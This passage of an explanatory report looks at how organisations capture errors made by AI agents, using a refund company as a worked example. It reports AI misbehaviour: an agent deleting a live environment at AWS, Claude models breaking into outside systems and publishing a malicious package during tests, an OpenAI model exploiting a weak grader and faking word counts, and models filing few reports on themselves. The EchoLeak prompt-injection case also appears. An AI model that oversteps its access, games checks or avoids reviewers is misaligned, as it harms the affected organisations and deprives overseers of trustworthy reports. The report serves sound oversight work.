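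Wiles recommends naming a human owner for every agent, who would be "the one who’s held responsible" if the agent does something wrong (Dunham, 2026, *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). That would stop people from blaming Kevin, but it might give the owner a strong reason to keep quiet about Kevin's mistakes. A company can reduce this conflict by making the owner responsible for getting errors recorded and investigated, and by deciding separately whether anyone is at fault.

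### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the agent's output had not gone through the approval that human work usually needs.

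In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon added safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

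Amazon said its AI tool Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless someone changes the setting, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company also said that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence.

The two sides also disagree about the second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event did happen, but in another part of Amazon. The Financial Times had already reported Amazon's position that the event did not affect a "customer-facing AWS service".

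The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved and doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The newspaper's sources say that engineers let the agent work without supervision, which fits Amazon's point about permissions. The outage may have required both a poor choice by the agent and excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same environment, and peer review would help in either case. But a skilled engineer might never have considered deleting it, in which case the agent's behavior is also a cause that somebody should investigate.

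Employees could draw different lessons from these accounts. An engineer might conclude from Amazon's that if an agent does damage with their permissions, the company will call it their mistake. One version of the statement, printed in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, even contains the phrase "user (AWS employee) error", which is close to Elish's crumple zone. The engineer could also notice that Amazon reviewed the event, changed the access rules for everyone and says it reviews incidents to learn from them, whatever their effect on customers. Amazon did not say whether it disciplined the engineer involved, which would probably matter more to colleagues than the wording of a press statement.

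The Financial Times account makes it easier to admit that an agent did something nobody intended. But it isn't entirely reassuring, because its sources also fault the engineers who left the agent unsupervised. If staff saw the outage coming, an employee might wonder whether anyone had warned the company and whether the warning made any difference.

A few weeks later the question of what to record came up again, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours (Fortune, 2026). An internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to CNBC reporting cited in a later Fortune (2026) article. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had let a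 user error spread too far. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but an employee who saw it could easily conclude that reports shouldn't mention AI, and the company would then have trouble counting the cases in which AI played a part.

### When another company supplies the agent

Amazon makes Kiro, uses it, and sells access to it, so it could lose customers by blaming the agent for an error. Most companies buy at least some of their agents from someone else, which creates different reasons not to report errors.

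The refund company might rent its language model from one supplier and its payment software from another, while its own staff write the refund policy. An employee who sees a double shipping refund can't tell whether the model misread the policy, the policy was unclear or the payment software ran the instruction twice. They may assume the supplier already knows, or that the company can't change the supplier's model. The doubt that hospital staff express about reporting would then be partly justified.

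Managers could also have reasons to discourage a report. If the company wants the supplier to pay for the damage, a written statement that its own employee approved the refund could weaken its case. Hospital surveys provide little evidence on this, so these effects are plausible guesses. The company can test them by asking staff what they would do if they thought the supplier had caused an error.

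### Pressure to use AI and reasons to hide it

Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did, according to Engadget and TechRadar. A target like this makes reporting errors awkward because an employee who reports an AI tool's mistakes may seem unwilling to use it, especially if colleagues are openly resisting it.

Some employees do want AI to fail. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In the survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. According to Fortune's account, sabotage included tampering with performance reviews and deliberately doing poor work to make AI look bad, but also entering company secrets into public AI tools and using tools the employer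 hasn't approved. Employees who did only the last two may be enthusiastic about AI. Writer also has a commercial interest in showing companies that their AI programs need help. For both reasons, the 29% is a poor estimate of how many employees want AI to fail.

Unapproved tools are the bigger problem for error reporting. Suppose a refund approver pastes long complaints into a personal chatbot to summarize them, and the chatbot invents a promise the company never made. The approver can't report the error without admitting to using a forbidden tool and perhaps to sharing a customer's data. The company also has no log of the chatbot's runs, so it won't find the error by sampling its logs.

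Employees may also pretend to use AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 13% of workers in one survey had done a task by hand while appearing to use an AI tool, and only 6% thought their managers accurately understood how often employees use the tools. If staff quietly redo the refund agent's work and the company records it as the agent's, the agent will look more reliable than it is. The errors that staff corrected never reach the reporting system, even though nobody has lied about a particular error. The hospital surveys have no close equivalent, since nurses seldom have a reason to credit a machine with their own work.

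Embarrassment may have the same effect. Someone who used AI to write a message they were supposed to write themselves may choose to take the blame for a factual mistake rather than admit that it came from the AI. The company would then record a human error and train the employee, while the AI tool keeps making the same mistake for other people.

### Silence among people who build AI

In October, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing company shares.

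The 82% figure is weaker evidence about error reporting than it seems. The respondents build AI, and many of their concerns may have been about a product's future rather than an error that had already happened. The question also named professional risk as the reason for silence, so the answers can't show whether fear matters more than lack of time or doubt that anything will change. And the figure describes the whole industry only if the respondents were typical of it.

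A company can promise not to punish an employee for reporting an error, but it can't promise that other employers won't hold the report against them. In a small industry where people change jobs often, employees may still fear for their reputations even when their company has a good internal policy.

Employees can also answer a survey without revealing their concerns. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a global consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same topics with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 interviews, depending on which ratings counted as favorable, the employee raised a serious concern about a topic they had rated well in the survey. Even in the interviews, employees softened their criticism, avoided saying who was responsible and left out details. How guarded they were depended on whether they saw the exercise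 as legitimate. The sample is small and comes from one firm, but the result is a reason to be careful with a staff survey in which almost everyone says they feel safe reporting errors. The refund company would learn more by asking employees what happened the last time someone reported an error.

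## What to report and what a report should contain

Before the refund company asks its staff for more reports, it has to decide whether it wants to hear only about errors that did harm or about near misses too.

### Harm only, or near misses as well

If an organization asks for reports only of errors that caused harm, it will receive few reports, and each will clearly deserve attention. Governments usually set the same threshold. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine industries and found that compulsory schemes generally cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries.

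The drawback is that the company learns about a fault only after it has hurt someone. Near misses are more common and can reveal the same fault earlier. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every case of harm. A company shouldn't plan around either number. The first covers only incidents that staff chose to report, which leaves out most harm.

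Near misses are also easier to admit. An approver who rejects a $4,000 refund on a $400 order has done the job well. According to Wei and Heim, safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

Reports take time to sort. The refund agent makes an estimated 800 errors a month, based on the log sample. If staff reported half of them and a colleague spent 15 minutes sorting each report, the work would take 100 hours a month. If each report came with its run log and software grouped the duplicates, sorting might take two minutes a report, or about 13 hours a month. The company should therefore ask for near misses, but first make each report quick to handle. For trivial errors, such as a greeting with the wrong name, a button that adds one to a tally is enough.

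### A definition staff can apply in seconds

Many hospital staff stayed silent because they didn't regard an event as harm, so a definition that begins with harm will lose reports. Wei and Heim list other starting points, including a list of reportable events, a type of system behavior or a breach of procedure. They leave open which suits AI. For people who handle refunds, behavior is the practical choice because they can see it. The company might write:

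*Report any case in which the agent did, or was about to do, something that needed stopping, correcting or undoing.*

A few examples can follow the rule, such as a wrong amount, a wrong customer, a promise the policy doesn't allow, or an agent's claim to have done something it hadn't. An employee can apply the rule without deciding what caused the error or whether it harmed anyone.

Exceptions to reporting rules are risky because people use them to leave out incidents worth reporting. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. According to a study cited by Wei and Heim, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. If the refund company exempted errors that staff had already corrected, it would lose nearly all its reports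 of near misses.

Reporting can be very good when the event is clear. Another study in their review estimated that American aviation records 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, far above the share of harm that any hospital records. A bird strike is easy to recognize and is seldom anyone's fault, which probably explains much of the difference. Wrong refunds are harder to recognize, so the company should test its definition by asking approvers and engineers to classify ten old cases. It can add an example to the definition wherever they disagree.

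### One fault in thousands of runs

A company with run logs can count a recurring failure once as a fault and also count every occurrence. In the split-delivery example, the 200 double refunds should be included in the capture rate, and the policy wording that caused them should go on the repair list as a single fault.

Two errors share a fault if one correction would have prevented both. Nobody knows whether errors share a fault when the first reports arrive, so each report should have its own record until an investigator links it to a fault. Errors that the investigator finds by searching the logs count toward the fault's total but not as staff reports.

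Any money threshold for reporting should apply to the total cost of a fault. If the shipping fee is $6, the 200 double refunds cost $1,200, but a $50 threshold applied to each refund would exclude all of them.

### Seven choices from nine industries

Wei and Heim drew their lessons from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They wrote for governments, but a single company also faces most of their seven design choices.

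| Choice | Options | At the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning or accountability | Learning, with discipline handled elsewhere |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Staff and customers report to one team |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | One form, with security cases passed to specialists |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everyone reports the last two, engineers all four |
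| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law | The company can set a work rule but not a legal penalty |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The company chooses |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Investigation and sharing with suppliers |

A hazard is a condition that makes harm possible, and it becomes a situation once it can affect the outside world. The ambiguous wording about split deliveries was a hazard in the draft and became a situation when the agent began to use it. Engineers can catch a hazard by testing, but approvers see only the situation and its results.

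The choice of purpose shapes the other choices, and few systems try to serve both learning and accountability. The comparison classifies 28 systems from seven of the industries, leaving out workplace safety and health care because reporting there is too scattered. Fifteen of the 28 aim at learning, including all four that take reports from employees. The Federal Aviation Administration runs two of those four, and reports to them can lead to regulatory action. NASA runs the other two, one for aviation and one for railroads, and they only publish information.

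An independent operator doesn't guarantee success. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined NASA's rail scheme, and some left because they thought it ineffective. A company that copies the aviation form without persuading its own teams may also find that few of them take part.

Customers should also be able to report errors. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The refund company's customers will complain to its service desk, so staff there need a way to turn a complaint into an error report.

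### What an investigator needs to know about an agent

A form designed for hospitals would miss many of the causes of an AI agent's error. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods for analyzing human error and sorted the causes into three groups.

System factors stay the same in every run. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors vary with the case. They are the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's behavior. Calling them cognitive doesn't imply that an agent thinks as people do. The agent may overlook an input (observation), miss its significance (understanding), choose a bad course (decision-making) or carry out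 a sensible choice wrongly (action execution).

A cognitive error is the last in a chain of causes, so "the agent misread the amount" is an incomplete explanation. The investigator still has to ask what made the misreading likely and why no code caught it. A company that uses a supplier's model can examine its own prompt and scaffolding, but it needs the supplier's help to examine the training data. The report should allow "unknown" as an answer.

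Even a well-publicized incident can't be fully explained without logs. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

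*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on advice from 23 experts about how to report attacks against agents. It adds several records to the earlier framework, most of which would also help with ordinary errors. One is a record of everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant false information there long before it does damage. Another is the chain of delegation, which shows who or what started the task and whether the agent acted under its own account or with an employee's permissions. That record would have made it easier to settle the argument over Amazon's December outage, which was partly about permissions.

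The report should also list the tools the agent had available and the tools it used, and state how much autonomy the designers intended and how much the agent had in practice. The refund company's design requires a person to approve every large refund, but if the approver spends two seconds on each, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the design suggests.

The list includes the tokens that agents use to log in to tools. A company should record which token the agent used but leave the token's value out of the report, since anyone who read the report could use that value to log in.

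### What a person types and what the log supplies

Approvers are unlikely to fill in all this by hand. Hospital staff complained about long forms and retyping information their employer already had. A button beside each case can identify the run and attach its log, so the approver only has to add what the log can't contain.

| Typed in two minutes | Attached from the run log and company systems | Added later by an investigator |
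|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Run identifier and times | Harm or near miss |
| What should have happened | Model, prompt and policy versions | System, contextual and cognitive causes |
| How you noticed | Messages, and what the agent read | Related runs |
| Whether money moved or a message went out | Tools available, tools used and their replies | Certainty of each finding |
| Anything that needs urgent attention | Memory, permissions, delegation and approvals | Legal duties, if any |

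Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reports to outside bodies, and two of its features are worth using in internal reports. Under the template, reporters should describe what the system did and avoid explaining why. They can also mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, which is better than forcing them to guess. The template allows for initial, follow-up and final reports, so the first one can be short.

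The typed part should include at least one box for free text, because the employee's own words may describe an error that fits none of the listed categories. Pustozerova and colleagues prefer fixed categories in standardized reports because a narrative can reveal private details. That is sensible for reports that leave the company, and someone can remove the free text before sharing them.

### Keeping logs without keeping everything

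A report can't include a log that the company has already deleted. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, but some of the failures in Wu's personal assistant lasted 60 days. A company that relies on its supplier's copy could therefore find an error after the supplier has deleted the logs. Some customers also arrange for the supplier to store nothing.

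Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer when an investigation needs them or when the agent does risky work such as spending money. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack on an agent's memory may take longer than that to discover. Six months is a reasonable start for the refund company. Filing a report should automatically stop the deletion of the log for the reported run.

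These logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only what an investigation needs, replacing names with codes, limiting access and recording who opens each log. They add that attackers can sometimes work out whose name a code replaced. Most readers of a report need only a redacted version, and a few investigators can have access to the full log. The log also shows how long each approver looked at a case, so before staff find this out, the company needs a rule about who may use that information.

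### When a report may create a legal duty

The person filing a report shouldn't have to know the law. The form can ask a few factual questions, such as whether anyone was hurt, whether someone's personal data reached the wrong person and whether the agent may have treated people unfairly. If any answer is "yes" or "don't know", the organization should alert a lawyer the same day, because some legal deadlines are short.

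| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Applies since August 2, 2026, with related rules delayed |
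| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | The same events as SB 53 | 72 hours | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

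It is doubtful whether Article 73 of the EU AI Act binds many companies before December 2027, because the section that defines which systems are high-risk has been delayed, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, also moved most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For AI built into regulated products, Pustozerova and colleagues give August 2, 2028. The amendments left other duties, including Article 73, on their original dates, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, so a company that might fall under Article 73 should get legal advice now.

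The recipient of serious incident reports has also changed. If the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the system and receives the reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate EU duty to report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

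Few of these rules would apply to the refund company. It doesn't develop a frontier model, and refunds are unlike the hiring and credit decisions that the EU treats as high-risk. Its most likely legal duty comes from privacy law. If the agent emails one customer's details to another, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may give the company 72 hours to notify the authorities. The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, so they could run out while a report sits unread over a long weekend.

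A legal duty to report externally can also discourage internal reports. Wei and Heim cite research in which people feared being identified even inside their own organization, because the law required the organization to pass on reports with names. The lawyer should write the external notice separately and leave out the employee's name wherever the law allows.

### How hospitals record the part AI played

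A nurse who reports a wrong dose may not know that software suggested it. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI-related safety events to an outside body, such as a patient safety organization, after removing identifying details. Following the guidance is not a condition of accreditation.

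Sharing of this kind depends on what the hospital's own form records. If the form has no question about AI, the hospital will find only the cases where someone happened to mention it. A better form includes the question "Was an AI tool involved?" for every event, with "don't know" as a possible answer. The question should be about involvement because staff can often answer that at once, while the cause may take weeks to establish. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's reporting framework makes a similar distinction by asking whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

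Other companies can use the same question. If Amazon had recorded AI involvement separately from cause, it could have kept the deleted reference to AI in its document while the argument about blame continued.

### A completed report

Suppose the refund agent asks an approver to confirm a $4,000 refund. The approver opens the order, sees that the customer paid $400, rejects the refund and presses the report button.

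| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Summary says the customer paid $4,000. The order says $400. | Approver |
| What should have happened | Refund of $400 | Approver |
| How noticed | Amount looked too high for a desk lamp, so I opened the order | Approver |
| Money moved or message sent | No | Approver |
| Urgent | Yes, could affect other orders | Approver |
| Versions | Model and policy unchanged for three weeks; order tool updated at 8:00 today | Run log |
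| Tool reply | Order total "400.0" (before the update, "400.00") | Run log |
| Agent's action | Requested payment of 4000 | Run log |
| Memory | Nothing read or written | Run log |
| Permissions and delegation | Agent's own payment account; task started by customer's message; approval required | Run log |
| Classification | Near miss | Investigator |
| System factor | No code compares the refund with the order total (known) | Investigator |
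| Contextual factor | Tool changed its number format (known) | Investigator |
| Cognitive error | Observation: agent overlooked the decimal point (estimated) | Investigator |
| Related runs | 3 of the 900 other refunds since 8:00 | Investigator |
| Legal duty | None identified | Investigator |

The three related runs were small refunds that went out automatically. Customers who had paid $4, $6 and $9 received $40, $60 and $90, so the company lost $171. The fault therefore caused three incidents and one near miss, and employees saw only the near miss. Engineers can block any refund larger than its order that afternoon, without waiting to learn why the model dropped the decimal point in only four runs.

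## Errors found by logs, monitors and the agents themselves

In the decimal-point example, an approver caught one bad refund and an investigator found three more by searching the run logs. Better software might find some of these errors without staff having to report them. Microsoft's records suggest that software catches most of the incidents a company knows about, but a smaller share in generative AI than in ordinary services.

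### What people caught at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. The incidents include slow responses and failed installations as well as bad answers.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
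|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Engineers took about 70% longer to bring generative AI incidents under control than incidents in other services. Microsoft keeps the actual times secret, so only the relative difference is available. People raised fewer false alarms than monitors did in generative AI, but monitors were slightly more accurate in other services.

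Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor reported them, partly because the alert often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Reports from people also went to the wrong team more often than those from monitors (14.3% against 9.3%). The refund company's report button attaches the run log, which should reduce that disadvantage. But generative AI incidents took longer to resolve whether a person or a monitor reported them, so human reporting can't explain the whole delay.

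These data are old by the standards of AI. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. More recently, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that monitors at Microsoft detected about 74% of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025, which leaves about 26% for people. This doesn't show that people's share fell from 38%, because the newer study covers only severe incidents on a platform that runs models, and most were breakdowns such as timeouts, which monitors find easily.

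Neither study could include errors that nobody noticed. Monitors detected 61.7% of the generative AI incidents that Microsoft knew about, but the share of all errors they detected could be far lower.

### Why a wrong answer sets off no alarm

Ordinary monitors check whether a service responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error. One Microsoft monitor raised an alert when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. A shipping refund issued twice would pass all these checks, because the payment tool responds promptly and confirms that each payment succeeded.

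*FailureAtlas* (2026) calls such failures silent and calls crashes loud. A developer found one of the silent bugs in its catalog only by reading the raw output while investigating a different error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the public incidents it could verify were silent. That figure covers only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the silent share of all failures may be higher. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, 14.5% involved a service that ran normally but produced bad output or filtered content wrongly.

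To catch a silent failure, a monitor has to check the result. This is easy when the result can be compared with a fact. If the refund agent tells a customer that the money is on its way, software can look for the payment. The monitor should look for missing steps as well as wrong ones, since most failures in the test data of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) were omissions. The monitor in that study learns only from successful runs, so a company could try the approach before collecting many examples of failure.

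Some errors leave no fact for a monitor to check, so a person or a model has to read the output. Wu found that a person had noticed most of the silent failures in one personal assistant, and set up a language model to criticize the assistant's output every day. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had bugs and once wrongly reported that a text had been cut short. Half an hour of human reading a week still found more than the automated checks did. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up, describes a further attempt to automate that reading.

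Wu also examined whether the system's audit could have caught 15 of the incidents in advance, and found that it would have fully prevented none of them. The checks Wu added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 from recurring. A monitor is therefore much better at finding an error the second time, and a person's report often makes that second detection possible.

Monitors can also break without anyone noticing. For months, 67 of Wu's checks ran no code but still recorded a pass. Wu discovered this by introducing a fault on purpose and seeing that a check didn't react. The refund company can do the same by putting a few wrong refunds through a test copy of its system every month.

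### A trigger list for run logs

Many hospital triggers are signs that something needed fixing, such as a nurse giving an antidote, a surgeon operating again, or a patient returning to the hospital soon after going home. These events do not prove that someone made an error, but they are less common when everything goes well. A company's logs and payment records contain similar signs.

| Hospital trigger | Trigger for the refund agent | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
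|---|---|---|---|
| Staff give an antidote | Someone reverses a payment | Wrong amount or customer | Customer changed their mind |
| Patient returns to surgery | The same tool fails three times in one run | Agent guessed at missing data | Brief outage |
| Patient moves to intensive care | A person overrides the agent or takes over the case | Near miss | Manager made an exception |
| Patient is readmitted within 30 days | Customer complains or writes again within a week | Refund never arrived | Slow bank |

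These triggers complement the simple comparisons described earlier, such as checking whether a refund is larger than the order. They can find an error that nobody thought to write a rule for, if a person or system reacted to it.

Triggers differ greatly in how much reading they require. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 40,000 logs contain one of these triggers, each log contains only one, and a reviewer needs five minutes per log. The results might look like this:

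| Trigger | Logs flagged | Real errors | Minutes of reading per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed payment | 150 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Human override | 250 | 125 | 10 |
| Customer complaint or second message | 1,200 | 170 | 35 |
| Repeated tool failure | 400 | 25 | 80 |
| None (random sample of all logs) | – | 2% of logs read | 250 |

Reading all 2,000 would take 167 hours. The company could instead read every reversal and override, which would take 33 hours and find 225 errors. It could then read a random tenth of the other two groups in another 13 hours, find about 20 errors, and estimate that the two groups contain about 195. It would still need its random sample of all logs to account for the 380 errors that left no trigger.

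Comparing overrides with reports also measures how willing staff are to report errors. In this example, approvers stopped 125 real errors, but staff filed only 60 reports of any kind, so approvers corrected the agent at least 65 times without filing a report.

A trigger that finds few errors can still be useful. Checking repeated tool failures takes 80 minutes per error found, but it may be worth the time if it finds the more damaging errors.

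### False alarms and the people who check them

Because errors are rare, even an accurate monitor can overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Its false alarm rate affects their workload more than the share of errors it catches. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the 800 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 39,200 correct runs. It will raise 720 true alarms and 1,960 false ones, so nearly three in four are false, and checking all 2,680 takes 223 hours. If engineers reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the total falls to 1,112 alarms, of which about 65% are real.

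People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the AI company's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The refund company could have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags.

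### How Anthropic found its 2026 incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model was told to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

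| What happened | How the case came to light |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems in four runs | Log search, July |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | The same search |
| An internal research model broke into outside systems | The same search |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Staff found unsearched logs in August and scanned them |
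| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported it on August 4 |

None of the first four errors was found through a staff report or an outside complaint. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the July search began two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three cases, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. PyPI, the public library for Python software, had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic and the firm that built the tests did not know about the open connection until the search.

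The fourth case dated from January. Anthropic explains in its September assessment that the July search had missed a set of logs, which staff found while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million logs in two stages, much as hospitals do with triggers. It first used simple clues, such as public web addresses, to narrow the logs to 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. People spending five minutes on each of those would have needed more than 700,000 hours. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

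The evidence had been in the logs for months, but Anthropic had no reason to search for it until another company made a disclosure. Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test logs. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and probably nobody was watching them, so the absence of staff reports doesn't suggest that anyone was afraid to speak.

### Agents that file reports

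An agent is present at every one of its runs, so it could in principle report errors that no employee sees. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems through which agents report incidents they cause or witness. An agent may also see effects of another agent's actions that the company running that other agent cannot. The refund agent, for example, might notice that a courier's agent keeps confirming delivery of parcels that never arrived.

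One danger is a flood of worthless reports, which attackers could also create to distract from real incidents. Chan and colleagues suggest filtering reports and linking agents to identifiable people or companies. They also recommend confidential reporting, as in aviation, for companies that worry about their reputations.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether four models would report their own misbehavior when given tools for alerting a reviewer. The tasks were designed to provoke misbehavior, such as relying on a leaked answer, and another model judged which runs should be reported. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of those runs on average.

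When the instructions required at least one use of the tools, the figure rose to 87%. When they tied the model's evaluation to using the tools, it reached 147%, because models filed more reports than there were cases, and the extra reports were about minor matters. A quota for staff reports could easily have the same effect. When models could choose a reviewer, they mostly picked an AI or a junior human and almost never the most senior one.

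Golchin and Wetter write that the models never reported severe misbehavior, but in their own example a model did report a case that the judge considered severe, though the model rated it as minor. Part of the problem may therefore be that models underrate severity, so a company shouldn't let an agent decide how urgent its own report is.

An agent also needs a working way to stop and call for help. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, the model accidentally broke its own target, recognized that it couldn't finish and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside system. Anthropic later replayed the research model's case, telling the model it could end an impossible task without penalty. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of its target going offline.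 The refund company should test its agent's stop command and treat repeated attempts to quit as a trigger.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

Models can also learn to report their own errors. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is prompted to write a separate confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can earn reward by admitting it without losing any for the answer.

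In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed a word count after each sentence to make the letter look correct, then reported in its confession that the counts were wrong. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

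In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess. This is a share of all answers, not just those that broke an instruction. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The figure comes from a small experiment that OpenAI calls a proof of concept.

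Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion rather than deception, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore less useful to the refund company, whose agent mostly makes honest errors. If the agent has misread $400 as $4,000, it probably won't confess. Hospital staff also stay silent about events they don't regard as errors.

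Like aviation's reporting system, OpenAI's method keeps admissions separate from the process that judges performance. But pilots have to believe they will be protected, and they may not. OpenAI's method builds the protection into the training calculation, so training can make confession more likely whether or not the model has anything like a belief about it. The protection is also broader than in a just culture, because it covers admissions of deliberate cheating.

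The bigger difference is that an approver who reports an agent's error has examined the case independently. A confession comes from the model that made the error, so any misunderstanding behind the answer may carry over into the confession. Confessions can add to reports from staff but can't replace them.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

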